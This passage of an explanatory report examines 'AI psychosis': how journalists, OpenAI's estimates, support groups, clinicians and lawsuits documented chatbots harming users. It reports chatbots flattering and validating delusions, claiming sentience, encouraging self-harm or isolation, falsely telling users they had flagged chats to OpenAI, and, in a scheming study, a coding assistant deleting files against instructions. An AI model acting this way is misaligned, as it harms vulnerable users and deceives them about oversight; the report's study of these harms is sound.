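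The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected on his blog the same day. Hill had opened by writing that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality, and Gruber replied that there was "zero evidence presented that ChatGPT caused" the delusions. Torres didn't sound stable to him, given the drugs he was taking, and Torres had brought up the simulation himself. Gruber thought the story had some of the spirit of *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film notorious for exaggerating the dangers of cannabis.

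Gruber was right that the story couldn't establish the cause. The evidence that Torres had no relevant history of mental illness came from Torres and his mother, and no medical history could show what would have happened without ChatGPT. But many people take sleeping pills or anxiety medication without losing touch with reality, so the drugs don't prove Gruber's version either. If he was right that Torres was already unwell, ChatGPT told an unwell man to stop taking his medication and cut himself off from his friends, which is also worrying. Gruber said he wasn't defending those answers.

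### The Journal and 96,000 shared chats

In early August, The Wall Street Journal found evidence in ChatGPT conversations that many users had shared online and search engines had indexed. The paper didn't have to rely on a family, a lawyer or OpenAI to provide them. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* describes how Sam Schechner, a reporter in Paris, heard about these logs and got Sam Kessler, a data reporter, to help find and collect them.

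Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which analysed 96,000 transcripts shared between May 2023 and August 2025. The Journal reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and identified dozens with delusional characteristics. Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis* describes one that lasted nearly five hours, in which ChatGPT helped a user invent a new physics. When the user wanted a break because he was "going crazy thinking about this", ChatGPT reassured him that some of history's greatest ideas had come from outsiders.

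"Dozens" means at least 24, and 24 out of 96,000 is 0.025%, or one shared chat in 4,000. That rate can't be applied to ChatGPT as a whole. The true share in the collection could be higher, because the reporters picked out the long chats and delusions can also appear in short ones. But the collection probably overrepresents delusional chats. Landymore calls it a "random assortment", but people chose what to share, and Klee observed that users in this state rush to share conversations they consider earth-shattering. The logs also don't show whether a user was writing fiction or what happened to the user afterwards, and the Journal wrote only that users "appeared to believe" the claims.

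The analysis was most valuable as a check on the earlier stories. Hill's subjects had contacted her, and Klee's had responded to a thread about psychosis. In the shared chats, ChatGPT was validating the same mystical and pseudoscientific ideas for people who had done neither.

That week OpenAI acknowledged that in rare cases ChatGPT "fell short" in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also said it had hired a clinical psychiatrist for its safety team in March. Anthropic didn't say in the Journal how often this happened with its own chatbot, Claude, but it changed Claude's instructions so that Claude would point out flaws in users' theories instead of validating them.

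### What OpenAI's employees described

For the November investigation, Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's permission, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Employees who speak with a company's permission tend to emphasize what it fixed, while anonymous ones may have grievances. The reporters helped readers weigh these possible biases by stating how many employees supported some of the disputed claims.

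They had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI in August. The count doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis.

The investigation found that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, although it had the world's largest collection of evidence about delusional conversations with ChatGPT. Its investigations team searched users' activity for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law requires it, child exploitation material.

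OpenAI learned of the problem from emails, as Hill did, rather than from its own telemetry. Altman received his in the same month as Hill, so the press didn't discover the problem before the company. Frances and Ramos had accused chatbot companies of failing to monitor adverse effects. Their evidence couldn't have shown this, but the employees' accounts largely support the accusation for OpenAI in the spring of 2025.

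| Date in 2025 | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| March | Emails reach Altman and Hill; the Utah complaint reaches the FTC | |
| 25 April | OpenAI completes the release of the flattering update | 25 to 55 days |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins to withdraw it | 3 days |
| 2 May | OpenAI explains what went wrong | 4 days |
| 4 May | Rolling Stone publishes | 2 days |
| 13 June | The Times publishes Torres's story | 40 days |
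| Early August | The Journal publishes its analysis; OpenAI admits failures over delusions | About 8 weeks |
| 27 October | OpenAI publishes its estimates | About 12 weeks |
| November | The Times publishes its investigation | Under 5 weeks |

How long OpenAI took to disclose the problem depends on what counts as disclosure. On 2 May, one to two months after the emails, it wrote that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health, but it didn't mention that anyone had written in. It made the admission about delusions four to five months after the emails and released the numbers after seven to eight months. The Times described the emails after about eight months.

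Counting the delay from March is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because a strange email from a happy customer isn't obviously a report of harm. But by June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was giving colleagues a presentation on how to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. The public waited more than four months after that for any figures. In mid-October, before OpenAI published them, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

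### Half a million people a week

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Heidecke's team analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs it wanted to find, and clinicians had reviewed the guides. It then estimated how many users showed each kind of sign in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
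|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |

OpenAI published only the percentages. The numbers of people come from multiplying those percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million users, so 0.07% becomes 560,000 people. The suicide figure for messages also uses a looser definition than the one for users, because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

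OpenAI notes that some users fall into more than one of the three categories, so the number of different people lies somewhere between 1.2 million and 2.96 million a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives about three million, which matches the sum of the three categories.

Comparing the 560,000 people with the 50 cases in the Times does not show what share of victims the press found, because the two numbers count different things. The 560,000 are people whose messages in one week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have received sensible answers and felt better. The 50 are people whom reporters could identify, over a much longer period, and whose crises somebody connected to the chatbot. ChatGPT must have harmed other people whom no reporter has heard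 of, but neither number shows how many.

The yearly total also can't be calculated from a weekly figure. It would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but it could be several million if they recovered and others took their place.

### What the estimate leaves out

The conditions OpenAI was looking for are rare, which makes them hard to count even with good tools. OpenAI concedes that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 out of every million users really show signs of psychosis. A classifier that catches 80% of them (560 people) and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else (999 people) would flag 1,559 people in total. That is more than twice the true number, and nearly two thirds of the flags would be mistakes. Human reviewers can correct for this by checking a sample of the flags, but OpenAI didn't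 explain in its post whether or how it did so for the 0.07% figure.

The choice of categories matters at least as much. OpenAI's taxonomy covers psychosis, mania and "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions", but the figure it published is for possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, became convinced over weeks of conversation that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet. A user like him might have an isolated delusion and no other symptom, so the best-known estimate of the problem's size may leave out some of the people who made it famous.

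Outsiders can't find out how OpenAI arrived at the figure. The Observer reported in April 2026 that members of the company's own council of outside experts on well-being did not know. One of them, speaking anonymously, said "a couple of things" were opaque. OpenAI has since added that its estimates are uncertain and may change significantly.

The sample's timing is also a problem, because OpenAI took it after replacing GPT-4o with a model that was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Its post contains no estimate for the spring, when people were writing to Altman, so readers can't tell whether the problem had shrunk by October, or by how much. Later figures may not help, as OpenAI warns that they may not be comparable. A company will find more distress once it starts searching for it, and more still as its classifiers improve. If the next estimate is 0.1%, more users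 may be in distress, or OpenAI may have become better at detecting it.

OpenAI estimated that the latest GPT-5 gave 65% fewer undesirable answers than the mid-August version in real conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The post doesn't give the original rate of such answers, so readers can't work out how many conversations went wrong. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, so the older model was bound to score poorly. The clinicians who graded answers also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

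Outside tests support the claim that newer models were better. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, gave five chatbots a simulated user who became steadily more delusional, according to The Observer. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 validated the delusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 didn't, and they became safer as the conversation went on. All of those models are now old, and a scripted test can't measure how often real users get into such conversations. But other researchers can run the same script, while nobody outside OpenAI can analyze its sample. Nicholls rated Grok the most dangerous of the five, and OpenAI's percentages don't cover it. A company that publishes its numbers may attract more criticism than a company with a worse record that publishes none.

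Like all telemetry, the sample can't show what happened to users after they stopped typing. Even users who try to alert the company during a chat may not succeed. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had studied Brooks's entire transcript. ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI for reinforcing delusions and causing distress, so he had good reason to think he had reported the incident.

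### Did the press inflate the problem?

There is a reasonable case that the coverage could lead a casual reader to mistake a few dozen cases for an epidemic. Much of it grew out of other coverage. Rolling Stone drew on Reddit, and the OECD's entry drew on both. Rebecca Ruiz of Mashable got the idea for her article partly from the Times, as she explained in *AI psychosis*, an interview for the Association of Health Care Journalists. A tip led the Journal to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and its story about him brought in a tip about another death. Torres appears in one article after another.

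Some journalists also treated OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed possible signs of certain conditions as a count of people whom chatbots had hurt. In April 2026, The Observer introduced its investigation by saying that chatbot dependence was "reportedly affecting hundreds of thousands of people every week", leading to breakdown and even death.

The press can't have created the phenomenon, because the emails to Altman and the complaint to the FTC came before the stories. OpenAI had every reason to choose a low estimate, and its figure was still about seven in 10,000 users a week. "Rare" is accurate for the individual user, but among 800 million users that share amounts to more than half a million people.

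Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the term "AI psychosis" lumps together conditions that psychiatrists normally keep apart. Journalists and researchers have applied it to people whose existing illness got worse, people who became ill for the first time, and people who fell in love with a chatbot. One academic definition is so broad that it would include someone whose anxiety and insomnia increased, which isn't psychosis. Nielsen and Osler also doubt that the delusions are new. People have long believed that they were prophets or were being persecuted, and a chatbot may only have given these beliefs a new subject. If doctors group patients by that subject, they may overlook illnesses that need different treatment.

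These are good reasons to avoid the term as a diagnosis, and Klee prefers "delusion" after talking to psychiatrists. But reporters did more to spread the label than to invent it. The teacher on Reddit had put "psychosis" in the title of her post before Rolling Stone contacted her, and Nielsen and Osler cite academic work from 2023 on chatbots and delusions.

They also think the worry has some basis. They describe "existential drift", in which someone slowly moves into a private world that feels shared because the chatbot agrees with them. This could happen without psychosis or even a definite delusion. If they are right, a classifier designed to detect emergencies would miss it, and so would a newspaper that needs a dramatic story.

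Publicity can also reveal old cases. The Observer reported the case of Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England, who became convinced in spring 2025 that Grok was alive. In April doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. His family had encouraged him to use his laptop because it kept him still, and the hospital let him keep his devices, so he went on talking to Grok from the ward. Months later he bought a phone with a built-in news feed and came across an article about the Human Line Project. He told his mental health worker what he had learned, and the worker agreed that it fitted his experience. Because his breakdown happened before he read about such cases, it is hard to attribute to media attention.

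## Reports from users, families and clinicians

Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, started the Human Line Project, a support group, after a member of his family spent weeks in hospital under a court order following a delusional spiral with ChatGPT. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brisson first contacted policymakers, lawyers and academics in Canada and the United States. They knew that AI was causing or worsening mental health problems but had no proper research on it. He decided he needed proof, so he began collecting stories on Reddit.

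The group grew quickly. An early Futurism article reported just over 50 submissions to the group's online form and about two dozen active members in its group chat. By January 2026 the group had around 200 members, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some were recovering from their own delusions, and others were there because of a relative or friend. Members told Futurism that they felt safe in the group, whereas people who told their stories on the open web met ridicule and victim-blaming.

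### What the form collected

Between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, the project's web form received 237 responses, 137 from people describing their own experience and 100 from relatives, partners and friends. Researchers at King's College London analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, published in September 2026. After they removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts remained. Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled their disagreements.

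The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. Only eight accounts mentioned recovery.

Short written accounts make it hard to tell whether someone was deluded. The pairs of raters agreed on only 71% of cases before the third rater stepped in. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.52. The researchers also had no contact details, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions or confirm diagnoses. They call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and don't claim to show how common such harm is or that chatbots caused it.

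The Human Line Project has an interest in the results because it works with lawyers who are suing AI companies. Brisson co-wrote the paper, but the King's researchers did the coding without him. Two of those researchers have received funding from OpenAI for other research.

The project's own totals are much higher. In March 2026 the Guardian, quoted by Stephen, reported that the project had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides and 90 hospitalizations. The project may have heard of the additional cases in other ways, so the totals don't necessarily conflict. But the King's team screened only the responses to the form, not cases that arrived in other ways, so its smaller numbers are safer to cite.

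Only 86 accounts gave the month the harm began, and most of those fell in the second and third quarters of 2025. The researchers note that in April OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and ChatGPT began remembering things across chats, but also that more people were using chatbots. The form's dates could have produced a similar peak, because it opened in the middle of the third quarter and someone harmed in 2023 is less likely to look for a form two years later. Someone who became ill in December may not have realized it by February.

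North America accounted for 68.6% of the reports. Three came from Asia, two from South America and one from Africa. This distribution reflects who had heard of a Canadian support group more than where chatbots cause delusions.

### Why relatives have to report

People who have lost insight don't recognize that they are ill, so until they recover, someone else has to report the harm. This creates a selection bias that most product complaints don't have, because a harm such as a rash from soap doesn't keep people from noticing it.

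The bias is visible in the King's data when the two kinds of account are compared.

| Coded as present | First-hand (95 accounts) | Second-hand (90 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |
| Use for companionship | 32% | 8% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

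The researchers also suggest that relatives may report more severe cases. That may explain part of the gap, but the two groups had almost the same rate of hospital admission, so a large difference in severity seems unlikely. Some of the gap probably arose because the form for relatives included direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether he had said the AI was conscious or alive. It had no question about insight, though, so the raters must have inferred that from what relatives wrote.

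Relatives' reports can also miss what the chatbot said, because relatives often haven't seen the conversation. Twenty first-hand accounts described a chatbot encouraging harm, but only one second-hand account did. The form is least likely to pick up someone who has lost insight and lives alone, because he won't report himself and nobody else knows.

Screening made the sample depend even more on relatives. The researchers discarded 42 of the 137 first-hand responses (31%), which came from the people who knew most about the conversations, but only 10 of the 100 second-hand ones.

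Some people complain while they still seem to hold the beliefs, but about something else. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* includes a complaint to the FTC from someone in North Carolina who accused OpenAI of stealing more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint". An official who took the complaint at face value would file it under intellectual property.

The people in these accounts are also older than those in the news. Their median age was 35, and only 13 were under 18, 12 of whom had reported for themselves. Adolescents had a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes in the 36 press cases that Chung and colleagues collected, according to the summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*. Parents of a harmed teenager may go to a lawyer or a reporter instead of a support group. Relying on only one of these sources would give the wrong idea of who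 is at risk.

### What forums show first

Online forums can quickly reveal a pattern of harm, before anyone has named it. A Reddit thread led to the first major press story about ChatGPT and delusions. A developer in Brisson's network found hundreds of pages, posts and manifestos online by people who seemed to be having the same kind of crisis. These people hadn't meant to report anything, but the developer had been through such a crisis and saw similarities in what they wrote.

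*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, February 2026) analysed 2,428 posts written between 2023 and 2025 in two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. The researchers used language models to help find recurring themes and give each post one main theme. Only 56 posts were mainly about mental health harms and harmful outputs, while 176 were about addiction, dependency and chatbots displacing relationships, and 153 were about relapse, recovery and support. The published percentages imply a total of about 1,185 posts, roughly half of those collected.

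Forums help fill a gap in press coverage, because newspapers rarely cover someone who deletes a companion app, reinstalls it a week later and feels ashamed. But a forum called ChatbotAddiction will contain many posts about addiction, so the proportions can't be applied to chatbot users in general. Another 146 posts were about the long-term dangers of advanced AI rather than chatbot incidents.

Nobody checks whether a Reddit story is true. One person can post it in several places or under several names, and a few very active members can make a problem look widespread. Zhu and colleagues had no information about the users' age, sex or country. They argue that anonymity probably makes people more candid about fear and dependence. That is plausible, but anonymity also means that nobody can call the writer to ask what happened next.

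### Collecting public posts systematically

Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched public posts for cases of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers didn't intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) shows how much sifting it takes to turn such posts into a usable collection. Many of the cases involve coding assistants, such as one that deleted files after being told not to. Few resemble the harms in this section, but the method could be adapted for them.

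They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or expressing shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. Each stage of the process left far fewer posts.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Kept by a cheap language model told to include doubtful cases | 183,420 |
| Scored at least 5 out of 9 by a stronger model | 895 |
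| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The first filter was meant to let in false positives, and the second rejected more than 99% of the posts that passed the first. The team identified about one incident for every 4,900 posts collected.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and the team compared their ratings with the model's. The model's agreement with the experts' consensus, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.77, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.70). The model could therefore apply the criteria about as well as a person. But the experts saw the same screenshots as the model, so a faked or cropped one could fool them too. Links to shared chats are more reliable because users can't edit them.

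The number of incidents also depends heavily on the team's threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubts about credibility. A threshold of 6 would leave only 182.

Searching for posts that express shock works for finding programmers whose assistant has wiped a drive. Deluded users tend to post in triumph, so finding them would require different search terms or starting from unusually long shared chats, as The Wall Street Journal did.

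### Chat logs donated by users

A form or a forum post contains only what someone remembers or chooses to tell. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations themselves, provided by 19 users who had been harmed or by their families. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read, so the researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a language model look for them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

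For the most sensitive categories, two researchers checked every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. Companies that estimate distress with automated tools also face the problem of false flags, and Moore and colleagues recommend "healthy uncertainty" about such figures.

The logs record the chatbots' behavior in much more detail than any form could. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told the user that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. In 21.2%, they claimed or implied that they were sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

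After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to bring it up. There was also no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so nobody can tell from the logs which of these behaviours are dangerous.

The sample is small and highly selected. The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion or were not in English. They recruited through a survey, the Human Line Project and journalists, and some participants had already appeared in well-known news stories. Because some of the same people may be in the logs, the King's data and the press, agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it looks.

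Allan Brooks is the clearest case of such overlap, because someone adding up reports from the press, users and the courts could count him three times. The New York Times profiled him, he moderates the Human Line Project's support group, and Futurism's *Reality Check* lists him among eight plaintiffs suing OpenAI. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, analysed his transcript after Kashmir Hill of the Times introduced them.

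### What Danish psychiatrists had written down

Psychiatric records provide more independent evidence, because clinicians write them for other reasons. A team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard at Aarhus University searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The notes ran from September 2022 to 12 June 2025, the day before the Times published its story about Eugene Torres.

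*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, a preprint from November 2025, covers 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots. Two researchers read the notes independently and judged that 38 patients had possibly come to harm. The most common problem was worsening delusions, with 11 cases. There were also six cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five of eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots in ways that might help, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

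The figure of 38 in 54,000, or about 7 in 10,000, isn't a rate of harm, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika. Some of the 38 might have got worse even without a chatbot. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and says that part of the increase over time is probably due to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

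Clinicians had recorded these cases one by one, but nobody saw them as a group until the researchers searched for them. Warnings also came from users and especially their relatives, who had been writing to Østergaard about chatbots since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Those messages began at least a year before the strange emails reached Sam Altman. As a professor in Denmark, Østergaard could publish a warning but couldn't change the product.

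Clinicians also depend on patients or their families to tell them about chatbot use. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), learned about most of his patients' chatbot use from the patients, who showed him the transcripts, and about the rest from their families. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis whose symptoms had barely improved after six weeks of treatment. His parents reported that he was becoming more secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who admit to using a chatbot may not say what they tell it.

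### Why companies and regulators seldom heard

The people who emailed Altman in March 2025 reached someone who could act, but they were writing to share discoveries. Users who tried to report harm often got no result.

After ChatGPT falsely assured Brooks that it had reported their conversation, he wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He offered the full transcripts and warned that others might be hurt. Adler (2025) published the replies in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. The support team first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When Brooks objected that this was a serious report of psychological harm, the team replied that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested using the thumbs-down button. He sent more detail and still got no sign that anyone had read it.

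Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, which receives an enormous number of messages and has many support staff who aren't equipped to help someone in crisis. But he found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag what ChatGPT said to Brooks, so the company didn't need Brooks to point out every bad reply.

Other users believed ChatGPT when it claimed to have passed on a message. In April 2025 someone in Pennsylvania complained to the FTC that it had promised human help and claimed to be contacting support every hour, while the user's blood pressure rose dangerously. Adler mentions a man who thought he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through the chatbot. He died that same month in a confrontation with police. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review. ChatGPT's false assurances made users less likely to look for a channel that worked.

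The mother in Utah who wrote to the FTC about her son had tried to find a phone number for OpenAI and couldn't. Hers was one of only 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the agency received in about a year, when the product had some 700 million weekly users. Many were about fake ChatGPT websites or subscriptions that were hard to cancel. One person had followed ChatGPT's advice on feeding a puppy, and the dog got sick. A few reports of delusions would be easy to overlook among the others, and the public saw them only because Gizmodo requested the records.

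### What a public form with medical follow-up would add

Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, suggest that regulators such as the MHRA, which oversees medicines in Britain, could start logging AI-related mental health harms, much as they log drug side effects. The researchers present this as one benefit of recognizing "AI psychosis" as a distinct condition, but warn that the evidence is thin and that the term implies a cause nobody has proved. Regulators could start before that debate is settled by recording that a patient had delusions and was using a chatbot heavily, and leaving the diagnosis to doctors.

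The main improvement over the Human Line Project's form would be follow-up calls. A clinician could confirm the diagnosis, find out whether the patient had recovered, and ask about drugs, sleep and earlier illness. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* shows why these details matter. The chatbot had supported the patient's delusions, and a journalist could easily have blamed it, but the doctors concluded that it was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

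Follow-up would also let the register combine a patient's own account with a relative's. The relative could report first, while the patient lacked insight, and the patient could add the transcript later. Knowing who was involved would keep the register from counting one person several times. The register should also record which model the person used and when the first warning signs appeared, since without this information nobody can tell whether an update made things worse.

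A form would still miss people who never hear of it, and nobody could calculate a rate from its reports without exposure figures from the companies. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on harmful events with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. That would cover some near misses that neither a family nor a doctor would think to report.

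Doctors and nurses would have to know when to use the form. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists take a "technological history", which means asking patients about their chatbot use as they would about alcohol or drugs. If the staff on Jim's ward had asked him about chatbots in April 2025 and had somewhere to send the answer, they could have reported his case months before he came across the news article.

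## Wrongful-death and injury lawsuits against chatbot companies

Allan Brooks sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025, after failing to get a useful answer from its support team. A company that ignores a lawsuit, as it might an email, can lose by default, and a judge can order it to hand over documents it would never have published.

Other families had already gone to court after two teenagers died by suicide.

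| | Sewell Setzer | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 14 | 16 |
| Company | Character.AI | OpenAI |
| Death | February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Family finds the chats | After his death, probably by July 2024 | After his death, by summer 2025 |
| Suit | October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| First press coverage | October 2024, with the suit | 26 August 2025, with the suit |
| Time from death to publicity | About 8 months | 4½ months |
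| Status | Settled in January 2026 | Pending in San Francisco |

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Setzer, who lived in Florida, had spent months talking to a Character.AI persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned what was in the conversations only after he died. She alleged that he became isolated and intensely attached to the chatbot, and that in their last exchange, after he had spoken of suicide, it urged him to come home to it. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* also reports her allegation that the chatbot drew him into sexualized conversations.

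Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, saying she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. She didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused the death of Garcia's son, but because the case continued, Garcia could still get to see Character.AI's internal records.

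A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Those cases came from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and none of the documents gave the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and allowed 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

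Because of the settlement, Garcia's lawyers will not question Character.AI's founders in front of a jury about when they first knew that children were discussing suicide with their product. A grieving mother has good reasons to settle, but the public, which has no say in her decision, has an interest in the founders' answers.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which Jay Edelson and other lawyers wrote for his parents, he had told ChatGPT by December that he found the idea of suicide calming. By March he was using it for nearly four hours a day. His parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but kept discussing suicide with him and encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family.

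His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. Without that search, their lawyers wrote, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever". They may be right, since OpenAI had the conversations but presumably didn't know that he had died, and his parents hadn't seen the conversations before the search.

The lawyers also wrote that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If the systems flagged the messages as he sent them, they detected the danger four months before he died, and the failure was that nobody acted on the flags.

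But the Raines filed before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, so the scores may not have come from OpenAI's internal records. The lawyers refer to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can use to score text and images for harmful content, so they may have run the family's copy of the chats through it afterwards. That would prove that OpenAI had the means to notice him, but not that it did. The New York Times later found that OpenAI wasn't searching conversations that spring for signs of self-harm. Software could still have been scoring his messages without anyone reading the results, and OpenAI's logs would show whether that happened.

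The tool also missed what was probably the most urgent warning. According to the lawyers, it gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, on the morning he died.

OpenAI responded to the suit the same day with a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It formally answered the suit on 25 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as arguing that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT didn't cause the teenager's death. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described years of suicidal thoughts before he used it. It also argued that he had looked for information elsewhere, including from another AI service, and had broken ChatGPT's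 terms of use.

Both sides may be quoting him accurately. The parents' own complaint includes a message in which he told ChatGPT he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides disagree about which of many thousands of messages mattered, and outsiders can't read the whole conversation to judge because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

To prove causation under California law, the Raines must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death, not that it was the only cause. His earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't by themselves defeat the case. A jury could find OpenAI liable on that standard even if a psychiatrist were still unsure what would have happened without ChatGPT.

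### What discovery has produced

Families can publish chat logs when they sue, but a company's records come out later, through discovery, if at all. For example, a filing in New Mexico's suit against Meta revealed internal company messages about romantic chatbots and teenagers.

The suits against OpenAI had produced nothing comparable by early 2026. On 14 November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their cases and the Raines' together. They wrote that discovery had not begun in any of the eight cases, although OpenAI had already asked the Raines for videos of their son's memorial services and a list of who attended. Edelson called those requests "despicable". Families who seek a company's emails through discovery may have to hand over private material of their own.

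In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve ChatGPT cases on 3 February and paused them all until another judge could take them over. The parties still had to discuss existing discovery disputes, but neither could file a motion to force the other to hand anything over. OpenAI had supported joining the cases. The Raines had opposed it, presumably because they had filed first and didn't want newer suits to slow theirs.

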